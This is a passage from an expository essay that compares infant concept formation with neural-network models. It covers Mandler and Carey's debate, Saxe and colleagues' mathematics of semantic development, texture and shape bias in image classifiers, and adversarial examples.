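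Nose width shows why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the dogs' noses averaged 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the cats' averaged 0.24 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The range within two standard deviations of the average is therefore 0.13 to 0.93 for dogs and 0.10 to 0.38 for cats. Almost any cat's nose falls within the dogs' range, but most dogs' noses are too wide for the cats' range. Nine of the 18 cats fell within the dogs' range on all ten measurements, while only two of the 18 dogs fell within the cats' range on all ten.

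In *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, French, Mareschal and colleagues then changed the infants' categories by using different photographs. They first picked dogs that looked alike and cats that varied widely, so that the dogs' measurements fell mostly within the cats' range. The network predicted that the asymmetry would reverse, and it did. Infants who had seen dogs spent 72.7% of their looking time on the new cat. Those who had seen cats spent 56.1% on the new dog, which was not reliably more than half.

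In another set of photographs, the dogs still varied more than the cats, but neither range contained the other. Infants now preferred the new kind of animal in both conditions, with preference scores of 61.3% after seeing cats and 63.0% after seeing dogs. The asymmetry therefore requires the dogs' range to contain the cats' range, not just to be wider.

Each condition had only twelve infants, but their responses matched the specific pattern the network had predicted for each set of pictures. Ten adults also sorted both sets, and none made more than one mistake in 36 pictures. Changing the photographs changed the infants' categories but not the adults'. In this task, at least, the infants were using a superficial concept, one that summarised the pictures they had just seen.

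It is harder to say what else the infants knew. French and colleagues accept that infants might already have had suitable categories and failed to retrieve them. *Infants' Daily Experience With Pets and Their Scanning of Animal Faces* describes earlier studies in which four-month-olds with pets at home responded differently from other infants, provided they often looked back and forth between the pictures. A network that starts from random weights has no such experience. *On the evidence for prelinguistic concepts* questions whether looking times reveal concepts, since an infant might look longer at a dog just because it looks less like the earlier cats than a new cat would. Perry (2015), in *To have and to hold*, argues that psychologists can learn from the asymmetry how infants form categories, but not whether they "have" a category of cats.

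### Mandler's second system

Mandler (2000), in *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Infancy*, accepts that young infants summarise appearances, but she denies that such summaries turn into concepts. In her account, perceptual categorisation is automatic and unconscious. Adults easily tell male faces from female ones without knowing which features they use, so they can't be thinking about those features when they think about men and women. Conceptual categorisation requires attention and concerns what things do.

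Part of her evidence comes from a task in which infants handle small, realistic models one at a time. After a series of models from one category, the experimenter gives them a model from a different category and measures how closely they examine it. Infants of 7 to 11 months distinguished animals from vehicles. From nine months they also distinguished birds from aeroplanes, though all the models had outstretched wings and similar shapes. But they did not distinguish dogs from rabbits, and they did not reliably distinguish dogs from cats until 11 months. Three-month-olds had distinguished cats from dogs in photographs, at least when the categories were shown in one order. If the older infants were only comparing appearances, it is odd that they could tell such similar shapes apart but failed to make a distinction that younger infants could make.

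Mandler and Laraine McDonough also tested what 14-month-olds infer about animals and vehicles. An experimenter gave a toy dog a drink from a cup, put the dog away, and offered the infant the cup with another animal and a vehicle. In other trials the experimenter turned a key against a toy car. Infants repeated the action on an object from the right group 67% of the time and on one from the wrong group 11% of the time. They were as willing to give a drink to a fish or a bird as to a cat or a rabbit. With objects they were unlikely to have seen before, such as an armadillo and a forklift truck, the figures were 72% and 13%. Few infants put a key to a dog even after the experimenter had done so, so they weren't simply copying what they saw. When the action suited both groups, such as going into a building, they extended it to both.

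The infants often generalized too broadly. They fed a bone to a bird as readily as to a dog, and put a toy person to sleep in a bathtub as readily as in a bed. Mandler concludes that an infant's first concepts cover whole domains, such as animals, vehicles and furniture, and that narrower ones come later.

She also proposes that infants form these concepts through what she calls perceptual analysis. An infant attends to a moving object and redescribes its movement in a form that leaves out most of the detail. The result might represent only that the object started moving by itself, or that it responded to something at a distance. It omits legs, fins and wings, so a dog and a fish fit the same description. The infant's concept of an animal is then a thing that moves itself and interacts with other things from a distance.

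### Carey's objection

Carey (2000), in *The Origin of Concepts*, reports Mandler's claim that there is "no known mechanism" for building conceptual representations out of perceptual ones. She agrees, and uses the claim to argue against perceptual analysis. Even a simplified description of paths and contacts covers only where things are and when, whereas an agent pursues goals and a cause makes something else happen. Carey thinks the mind supplies the ideas of agency and cause when it interprets a movement, so analysing the movement more attentively could not produce them. She suggests that infants have innate learning mechanisms for at least two domains, one for objects and physical causes and the other for agents and goals.

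Carey also has a smaller doubt about the experiments, because handling objects does not guarantee that infants will sort them by kind. In a study by Gretchen Van de Walle, nine-month-olds handled a series of red horses and then regained interest in a yellow horse, but not in a red pig. Carey finds the imitation results more convincing, because an object's suitability for a key is not visible.

Those results also have a perceptual explanation. In a commentary published with Nelson's *A welcome turn to meaning in infant development*, Kristin Shutts and Elizabeth Spelke point out that infants might see the first event as something with eyes and a varied texture getting a drink. They would then choose a bird over an aeroplane without any idea of what an animal is. Mandler's materials partly guard against this, since some of her birds had no facial markings except a beak and some of her planes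 had painted faces. Shutts and Spelke propose a better test, in which the objects have no telltale features and infants learn what sort of thing an object is from its behaviour. They cite a study by Carey and others in which 12-month-olds followed the "gaze" of a faceless object if it had earlier responded to a person, but not if it had only moved and beeped by itself. Infants of that age can evidently use an object's past behaviour, though the study did not test whether they use it to decide what drinks.

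Quinn and his colleagues reply that one learning process is enough. *Category Representation in Young Infants* argues that the first categories need neither language nor specialised processes, and may develop by enrichment. French and colleagues agree with Mandler, against Carey, that infants acquire their first concepts from experience, but they think later concepts form when less obvious information is added to perceptual categories. They also mention that the cat and dog asymmetry persisted at nine months in a task much like Mandler's, in which infants handled toy animals.

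The order in which categories appear supports Mandler's view less than it seems to. *The development of categorisation and conceptual thinking in early childhood* reviews a study by Quinn and Johnson in which two-month-olds looking at pictures separated mammals from furniture, but not cats from other mammals. Broad categories can therefore come first even with pictures. Mandler replies that any perceptual learner would pick up the largest differences in a set of pictures before the smaller ones. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the same kind of learning could produce the broad categories that she considers conceptual.

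### Learning kinds from shared properties

Timothy Rogers and James McClelland argued in their 2004 book *Semantic Cognition* that it could. They trained a network to predict the properties of animals and plants. Its internal representations first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally one item from another. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) explained this order by solving the equations for a simpler network.

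Their network is linear, which means that each unit passes on its weighted sum unchanged. The input x identifies an item, one table of weights W₁ leads to a middle layer, and a second table W₂ leads to the predicted properties:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

A network with a single table of weights could compute exactly the same predictions. The middle layer changes only how the network learns.

Saxe and colleagues use four items, a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with seven properties. All four grow. The canary and the salmon move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Only the canary flies, only the salmon swims, only the oak has bark and only the rose has petals. If each item has its own input unit and all items appear equally often, the input-output correlation matrix Σ is a constant multiple of a table with a 1 wherever an item has a property and a 0 elsewhere.

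Singular value decomposition splits such a matrix into a sum of separate patterns:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, v gives every item a position on some distinction, such as animal against plant, and u shows how strongly each property goes with one side or the other. The singular value s is the strength of the pattern in the data. Every item here has three properties, and it shares two of them with its nearest relative and one with each of the other two items. The square of s is the item's own three properties, plus the number it shares with each other item on its side of the distinction, minus the number it shares with each item on the other side.

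| Pattern | s² | s | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2.65 | 3.0 |
| Animals against plants | 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3 | 1.73 | 4.3 |
| Canary against salmon | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 6.9 |
| Oak against rose | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 | 6.9 |

The learning times follow from how the two layers depend on each other. Let a be the strength that a pattern has reached in the network so far. It is the product of a weight in the first layer and a weight in the second, and training changes each of these in proportion to the other weight times the remaining error, s − a. If the two weights are equal, as they nearly are when training starts from very small values, the strength grows according to

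τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a constant that depends on the size of the training steps. While a is tiny, s − a is almost equal to s, so a grows like money at compound interest, with a rate proportional to s. It then levels off at s. The time this takes is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/a₀)

where a₀ is the starting strength. The times in the table are in units of τ, for a starting strength of 0.001. With only one layer of weights the equation would be τ da/dt = s − a, and every pattern would reach half its full strength at the same moment. Broad kinds come first, then, because more properties distinguish them and because a network with a middle layer magnifies that advantage.

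The network's predictions go through corresponding stages. The next table idealises them, as if the network finished learning each pattern before starting the next. The transitions between stages are sharper when the starting weights are smaller.

| Patterns learned so far | Canary moves | Rose moves | Canary flies | Salmon flies | Rose flies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
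| What all have in common | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Animals against plants | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Canary against salmon | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At the third stage, the network correctly predicts which items move but can't tell a canary from a salmon. It has also become more likely to predict that salmon fly, although no salmon in its training data did. Children make similar mistakes, such as believing that worms have bones. Saxe and colleagues cite this example from Carey's work, and it is hard to explain if children simply add up facts they have observed.

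The theory also explains why children extend new facts more narrowly as they get older. If the network learns a new property of canaries by adjusting only the weights from the middle layer to that property, it extends the property to other items in proportion to how closely their middle-layer representations match the canary's. When it has learned only what all four items have in common, it extends the property fully to everything. After it has learned to separate animals from plants, it extends the property with strength 1 to the salmon and 0.21 to the rose. Once it has learned all four patterns, these strengths fall to 0.37 and 0.14. Mandler's infants, who fed bones to birds, behaved like a network at the middle stage. However, the network would extend any new property in the same way, while the four-year-olds in Gelman and Markman's experiments had begun to treat weight differently from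 breathing.

Learning categories this way also escapes a circle that had troubled psychologists. To know which features matter for a category, a learner needs to know its members, but to pick out the members it needs to know which features matter. The network learns both together. Suppose K₀ items in a category tend to have K₁ features, each with probability p, while features otherwise turn up with a lower probability q. In an environment of N₀ items and N₁ features, Saxe and colleagues show that the network can find the category only if

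(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × K₀K₁/√(N₀N₁) > 1

If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 features hidden among 1,000 items and 1,600 features scores 1.26, which is enough.

### What covariation leaves out

This partly answers Carey. The network starts with no categories, and its inputs make a canary no more similar to a salmon than to a rose. Yet it learns to group the two animals and uses the grouping to generalize new facts. The network also shows that a single learning process can produce broad kinds before narrow ones, so the same order in infants is weak evidence for a separate conceptual system.

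But the network is given its properties, such as "moves", and learns only what goes with them. This is a small omission if infants can simply see that a thing moves by itself. For Carey it is most of the problem, because she wanted to know how an infant gets from a moving shape to the idea of an agent. Saxe and colleagues list working out causal structure and assigning things to roles in events among the abilities that their model does not capture. Mandler thinks the first concepts are about these roles.

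The matrix doesn't record causes either. If "has wings" were on the list, the network would learn that wings go with flying, but it couldn't represent that birds use their wings to fly.

The network also has nothing like an essence. It calculates how typical an item is of a category as a weighted sum of the item's properties, as in prototype theory, except that the weights are learned from the data. The altered raccoon is therefore a problem for this network too. Adding "had raccoon parents" to the list of properties would change the total only a little, because it would be one property among many.

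Infants may give hidden properties a special role early. In *Animacy cues facilitate 10-month-olds' categorization of novel objects with similar insides*, researchers gave infants unfamiliar objects that opened to show their contents. Putting eyes on top helped the infants group the objects by what was inside. A linear network could not learn this, because one property's influence in such a network cannot depend on whether another is present. Networks with the usual non-linear units do not have this limitation, and *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extends the mathematics to them.

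## Image classifiers tested on filtered and retextured pictures

The network that modelled infants' looking times received ten measurements of each animal, so the researchers knew what information it could use, but a network that classifies photographs can use anything in the pixels. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked how a convolutional network (CNN) that had learned nothing abstract about objects could label new photographs accurately. Their question arose from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people still recognize them but networks misclassify them.

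They suspected that the photographs in an ordinary test are too similar to the training photographs. Both sets usually come from one collection, so they share regularities that have little to do with what an object is, such as the balance of coarse and fine detail. Earlier researchers had used such statistics to predict whether a photograph of a scene contained certain objects. To test whether a network relies on these statistics, an experimenter has to change them while keeping the objects recognizable.

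### Removing frequencies from a picture

Jo and Bengio used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a picture as a sum of striped wave patterns. Wide stripes, or low frequencies, carry gradual changes of light and dark, and narrow stripes carry fine detail. Their pictures measured 32 by 32 pixels. If X(w, h) is the brightness of the pixel in column w and row h, the contribution of the pattern with k waves across the picture and l waves down it is

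F(k, l) = (1/32) Σ X(w, h) e^(−2πi(kw + lh)/32)

The sum runs over all 1,024 pixels, and i is the square root of −1. Each F(k, l) is a complex number that gives the strength of one pattern and the position of its stripes. There are 1,024 patterns, with k and l running from −16 to 15. Adding them all reproduces the original picture exactly.

A filter sets some of the F(k, l) to zero before adding up the rest. The low-frequency filter keeps a pattern only if

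k² + l² ≤ r²

For CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten categories, Jo and Bengio set r to 11, which keeps 377 of the 1,024 patterns. For SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, they set r to 4.25, which keeps 61. People can still recognize the contents because most of a natural photograph's power is in its low frequencies. The power falls roughly with the square of the frequency. The random filter deletes each pattern with probability 0.1, whatever its frequency. Jo and Bengio chose the deletions once and applied the same ones to every picture. This filter leaves visible artefacts and sometimes distorts colours.

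They trained networks of 92 and 200 layers, each on one version of the pictures, and tested every network on all three versions. The table gives the 200-layer networks' error rates on CIFAR-10, in percent. The gap is the difference between a network's highest and lowest error rates.

| Training pictures | Ordinary test | Low-frequency test | Random-filter test | Gap | Gap with 92 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
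| Ordinary | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| Low-frequency | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 11.5 |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| All three | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

The network trained on ordinary photographs made more than four times as many errors on the low-frequency versions. Missing information cannot explain this, because a network trained on low-frequency pictures misclassified only 7.1% of them. The largest gap, 28 percentage points, came from training on randomly filtered pictures and testing on low-frequency ones. More than doubling the number of layers reduced the gap after ordinary training by two points and left the largest gap unchanged. The gaps were smaller on the house numbers, at most 7.9 points.

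Training on all three versions together nearly closed the gap. Jo and Bengio doubt that this network learned what the objects are. They think it more likely that the network became superficially robust to these particular changes, and that some other alteration would open a new gap. They may be right, but they did not test this network on any other alteration. Without such a test, no success could count against their argument, which is also the weakness of the entropy explanation of the monkeys' success with pairs.

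The results also show that the network depended only partly on surface statistics. After ordinary training, it still labelled 77% of the low-frequency pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. Jo and Bengio call it unfair to compare such a network with a person, who has seen objects in varied light, from many angles and partly hidden.

### Cats with elephant skin

Most people can see texture in a photograph but couldn't say which frequencies it contains. In 2018 many researchers believed that convolutional networks combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes, much as people were thought to do. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck had found in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (2016) that networks trained on photographs could account for human judgements of shape on several sets of test pictures.

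Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, set shape and texture against each other. They took networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, and used a program that repaints one picture in the texture of another. One result was a cat covered in elephant skin, which a standard ResNet-50 labelled "Indian elephant". The experimenters made 1,280 such pictures from 16 everyday categories. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and clicked on one of 16 icons. The shape score counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

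shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. The networks scored 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

The training pictures are part of the reason. A BagNet is a convolutional network whose units each respond to a small patch of the picture, so it cannot compare distant parts. A BagNet limited to patches of nine by nine pixels still ranked the correct ImageNet label in its top five 70% of the time. If patches this small are enough for that, training puts limited pressure on a network to learn whole shapes.

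Geirhos and colleagues then gave every photograph in ImageNet the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures had a shape score of 81%. It also transferred well to ordinary photographs, with the correct label in its top five 82.6% of the time, whereas the ordinary ResNet-50 reached 16.4% on the restyled ones. The retrained network was more accurate than the ordinary one under almost every distortion they tried. The exception was blurring, which is also the effect of Jo and Bengio's low-frequency filter. Training could thus move a network's shape score most of the way to the human score while making the network more dependent on fine detail.

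### Rearranged outlines

Shape can be local, like the curve of a cup's handle, or global, like the arrangement of the cup's handle, rim and base. Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, noticed that VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, made errors suggesting that it used only local shape. For the black silhouette of a bear with its curves straightened, the network gave the labels warplane, stretcher and couch, all of which have straight edges.

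To test this, they chose six silhouettes that VGG-19 could label, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they rearranged the parts, which kept most of the local curves but destroyed the overall shape. In another they kept the overall shape but gave it a sawtooth edge. Separate groups of ten people wrote down what they saw in each version.

| Silhouettes | VGG-19: correct label in top five | People, one second | People, unlimited time |
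|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 6 of 6 | 97% | 95% |
| Parts rearranged | 5 of 6 | 23% | 37% |
| Sawtooth edge | 0 of 6 | 92% | 97% |

The human scores for intact silhouettes come from 24 other objects. When the silhouettes had sawtooth edges, the correct label fell to 96th place on average in the network's ranking, and several of its top suggestions were curly-haired dogs.

Baker and colleagues conclude that such networks have no access to global shape, which is a slightly stronger claim than six silhouettes can support. VGG-19 gave the correct label about half as much probability after the rearrangement, although the rearrangement also damaged some local edges. The human scores may also understate what people could make out. One participant reported seeing pieces of a broken guitar in the scrambled violin, and every participant remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples of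 their kind.

Baker and the vision scientist James Elder later cut silhouettes across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves. According to eeDesignIt's *Brightest AI Models Don't Match Human Visual Processing*, these "Frankensteins" confused people but not networks. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) point out limits of this method in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*: flipping half of a symmetrical object changes nothing, and a plain silhouette can hide subtle changes.

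Shapes with no everyday meaning gave similar results. *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* reports that networks trained to tell squares from circles labelled a square "circle" when its sides were made of small curves, and a circle "square" when its edge was made of small corners. Networks were also trained to pick which of two polygons had more sides, a task that depends on a relation between whole figures. They learned it for polygons with three to five sides but fell to chance on those with six to ten. People learned the rule from a few examples and applied it to all the new polygons.

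These experiments support different claims that are easy to confuse. One is that networks identify objects by their surface texture. Another is that networks identify objects by small pieces of shape and ignore how the pieces fit together. VGG-19's success with scrambled black silhouettes fits the second claim but not the first, because a silhouette has no texture inside it. A third claim, which goes further than either, is that networks have no concept of the objects they label.

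### Reliance on texture

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reply directly to the 2018 experiment in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argue that the experiment's pictures favoured texture for networks and shape for people. The "texture" often included colours and bits of outline. It also filled the background, so it covered far more of the picture than the shape did. The icons that people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

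Pictures with conflicting cues also show only which cue a network favours. A network might classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant and still recognize cats well without fur texture. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted global shape by cutting each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the squares. A six-by-six grid disrupted local shape as well. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. Twenty people and a range of networks sorted the same photographs into 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

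| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

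ViT is a vision transformer, and the CLIP network is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions. EfficientNet and ConvNeXtV2 are convolutional networks newer than ResNet-50.

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy in the six-by-six shuffle and about a fifth when the texture was smoothed. The shuffled squares keep their texture, so a network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little accuracy in the shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that this older network relied mostly on local shape, and that this was mistaken for a reliance on texture in the conflict experiment.

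The smoothing filter is a fairly gentle test, since by the paper's own measurements this kind of filter leaves about half the texture in place. Even so, it reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy ten times as much as it reduced people's. The shuffle may exaggerate the importance of local shape, because it adds false edges where the squares meet, and Baker's sawtooth outlines showed how badly false edges can mislead a convolutional network. The evidence no longer supports the view that texture bias is a fixed property of convolutional networks. Modern training reduced the accuracy lost to smoothing from about 20% to 13% for the same ResNet-50 design, and ConvNeXtV2 lost 7.5%.

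The results also depend on the kind of image. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on satellite and aerial photographs, smoothing the texture substantially hurt performance. Fields and housing estates look like textures from above, so a network that uses texture in these photographs is using much of the visible information. On most of the medical images the team tried, removing colour substantially hurt performance.

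### Reliance on local parts

The local-parts claim has held up better for older networks. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the large squares were out of place and 28% when the small ones were. But people kept 96.5% of theirs with the large squares out of place, compared with a score of only 23% on Baker's rearranged silhouettes. Unlike a silhouette, a photograph of a dog contains a face and a paw that anyone can name wherever they are. So people also identify objects by their parts when the parts are distinctive enough, and a network that does so may be doing the same thing as a person.

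Doshi and colleagues designed a test that a network should not be able to pass by recognizing parts alone. An image generator made 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The generator started with noise and removed it in small steps. At each step, it estimated how to make the picture more like a wolf, rearranged the pieces, estimated how to make the result more like an elephant, and combined the two estimates. A network scores a point only if it labels both arrangements correctly. With nine categories, random guessing would get both labels right for about one pair in 81.

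Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks, which scored from roughly chance to nearly the human level. Three BagNets scored between 1% and 6%, so patterns at the joins between pieces do not reveal the answer. ResNet-50 scored 17%. A vision transformer trained on labelled photographs scored 24%, while SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match pictures with text, scored 78%. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to whether a network uses the whole shape.

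The shape score from the conflict experiment is also a poor guide to how well a network uses whole shapes. Training on repainted pictures raised the score a good deal but hardly changed performance on the anagrams. The score counts only answers that match either the shape or the texture, so a network that answered by shape once, never answered by texture, and got everything else wrong would have a perfect score. Training on the repainted pictures seems to have reduced the influence of texture without much improving the network's use of whole shapes.

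To trace how the parts come together in DINOv2, a transformer trained on photographs without labels, Doshi and colleagues also limited which patches of the picture attention could connect. The anagram score dropped sharply when patches in the middle layers could draw only on close neighbours, but hardly changed when they could draw only on distant patches. The network evidently combined information from across the picture. Baker and colleagues had found no sign of this in VGG-19.

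Baker and colleagues had also suspected that convolutional networks treat an object's outline like any other edge. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) examined this question in 25 transformers using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. Each probe learned from ordinary photographs to classify a patch as part of the main object or the background. The researchers then filled the object and the background with random textures or colours. Most probes still worked well, and several lost no accuracy. Probes of networks trained to label objects generally lost more accuracy than the others.

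They also tried the probes on artificial pictures of unrecognizable shapes. The probes tended to treat a region as the object if the other region surrounded it or if its edge bulged outwards, cues that people also use. Parallel edges gave unclear results, and symmetry had no clear effect. Probes on the early layers did fairly well on photographs but fell to about chance on the altered and artificial pictures, so they were probably detecting a surface statistic. In the middle layers of the better networks, the information about which region was the object no longer depended on the surface. A probe shows only that information is present, and the study did not test whether the networks use it to label objects. It also did not test people.

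Networks have also done poorly on other tests of whole shapes. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested 50 people and more than a thousand networks on familiar objects whose outlines had been broken into disconnected fragments. People remained highly accurate even when the outlines were very fragmented, while most networks were near chance. The tendency to join fragments into a contour grew with the amount of training data, and networks trained to do this also acquired a high shape score, so training may be able to remove this weakness.

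*TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tested seven vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. The test used artificial pictures that differed in topology, the properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether lines connect and how many holes they enclose. These properties can't be identified from any small part of a picture. Each question had five options, two of which were never correct. Guessing among all five would score 20%, and guessing among the other three would score 33%. At the easiest level, the models scored between 12% and 33%.

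This does not contradict the results from the probes. A model may encode which region is the object and still fail questions about how a tangle of lines connects, and information in the part of the system that processes pictures can get lost before the system produces words. Even the easiest pictures had a grid of 29 by 29 cells, and a person would probably have to trace the lines to answer, which is different from recognizing a wolf. All seven models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them. The local-parts claim therefore describes AlexNet, VGG-19 and the basic ResNet-50 well. It is false of the best transformers when they recognize objects, although some had serious trouble with other kinds of global structure.

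### Whether a classifier has a concept of the object

A network with a concept of a hen would presumably recognize one in a kitchen as well as in a farmyard. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed objects from scenes and pasted others in their place. They ranked each pairing by how differently ten classifiers represented the pasted object and the original. All 35 networks tested, including CLIP, became less accurate as the mismatch grew, by about 9 to 19 percentage points between the best and worst matches. Six representative networks also named the missing object correctly 13% of the time from the background alone, choosing from 1,000 labels.

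The background is often a useful clue, since boats are usually on water. It becomes a shortcut when the network follows it even though the object's appearance contradicts it. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained networks on pictures in which water birds almost always appeared over water and land birds over land. An ordinary network then recognized 77% of water birds over water but only 13% of those over land. Inserting part of a language model into the network raised these figures to 87% and 20%, but most of the shortcut remained.

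Some of these errors even come with evidence that the network recognised the object. Bersch and colleagues looked inside a vision transformer and found misclassified images in which many individual patches still indicated the correct object, but the network had failed to combine them into its final label. A simple procedure that gave more weight to the patches raised accuracy by up to 5.7 points. A wrong label is thus weak evidence that a network has no representation of the object.

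A correct label is weak evidence of a concept, because a classifier can get it right from shape alone, and shape is a perceptual feature just as texture is. A classifier that relied only on overall shape might well label the doctors' dyed and bleached raccoon correctly, but it would change its answer if the doctors also altered the animal's outline. Tests with altered pictures give good evidence that many networks have relied on narrower and more easily disrupted visual cues than people do. They do not settle whether a network has a concept of the object, because a system that only outputs labels cannot show what it would infer from a category.

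## Adversarial examples and features people cannot see

Jo and Bengio's filters visibly changed photographs, but the adversarial examples that prompted their study fool networks with changes that people often cannot see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the best-known case. They took a photograph that a network labelled "panda" and changed its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People saw the same panda, but the network labelled the changed picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

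### How invisible changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues reversed the usual training procedure, keeping the weights fixed and adjusting the picture to increase the error. To a picture x they added the change

η = ε sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here y is the correct label, θ stands for the weights, and J is the network's error. The gradient ∇ₓJ shows, for each number in the picture, whether raising it would increase or reduce the error. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every number moves up or down by the same small amount ε.

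Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of the n numbers in the picture, and the weights have an average size of m. If each number changes by a step of size ε with the same sign as its weight, the sum rises by ε × m × n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.01, each step adds only 0.00007 on average, but together they add about 10.5. If the sum is a label's score, and the network turns scores into probabilities in the usual way, the odds of that label rise more than 30,000-fold. Steps with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically changing the sum by about εm√n, or 0.03.

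Real networks show the same contrast. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* compares two sets of altered handwritten digits. Random noise with a typical size of 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 51%. A smaller adversarial change, with a typical size of 0.063, reduced it to 0%.

The weighted sum is a simplified explanation, though. If it were complete, a network's output should change almost linearly as the picture moves in the adversarial direction. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in that direction than in a random one.

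### From invisible changes to missing concepts

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that even classifiers with excellent test results "are not learning the true underlying concepts". They compared such a classifier to a Potemkin village, a row of false fronts that looks real only from the expected viewpoint. The argument is that someone who has the concept of a panda applies it to the animal, so an invisible change to a photograph would not change their answer. Because the network does change its answer, it must have relied on some surface statistic.

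But people may resist the change only because they can't detect it. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that this resistance may reflect the limits of human eyes more than the concepts people use to classify objects. Many birds have a fourth kind of colour receptor and see differences in plumage that people can't. If someone repainted a bird's feathers in colours that looked identical to people, other birds might no longer recognize it. That wouldn't show that the other birds had been relying on a meaningless cue. The argument against the network therefore depends on the further premise that the features people can't see have nothing to do with the category.

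### Learning from wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested that premise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They trained a network normally on CIFAR-10, then picked a new label for each training photograph, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They altered each photograph just enough for the network to give it the new label, and stored it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

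Next they trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They did this both with training labels picked at random and with labels set by a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog a cat. The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that learned what the pictures visibly show would call every dog a cat and score close to zero. The table gives accuracy on the unaltered photographs, in percent.

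| Training collection | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered photographs, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks could only have learned to recognize real dogs from the invisible patterns, so those patterns carry information about dogs.

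Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. Let y be +1 for pictures in a category and −1 for the others. A feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to every picture. The patterns in the experiment are useful but not robust. Training does not favor a tail or an ear over an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see.

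In a sense the new network copied the old one, whose responses guided the alterations. But it copied something the old network had learned from correctly labelled photographs, and what it copied worked on photographs that neither network had trained on.

In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues made a set of training pictures that kept mainly the features used by a network trained to resist adversarial changes. An ordinary network trained on these pictures was fairly accurate and also resisted such changes. So the vulnerability depends on what the training pictures contain as well as on the network.

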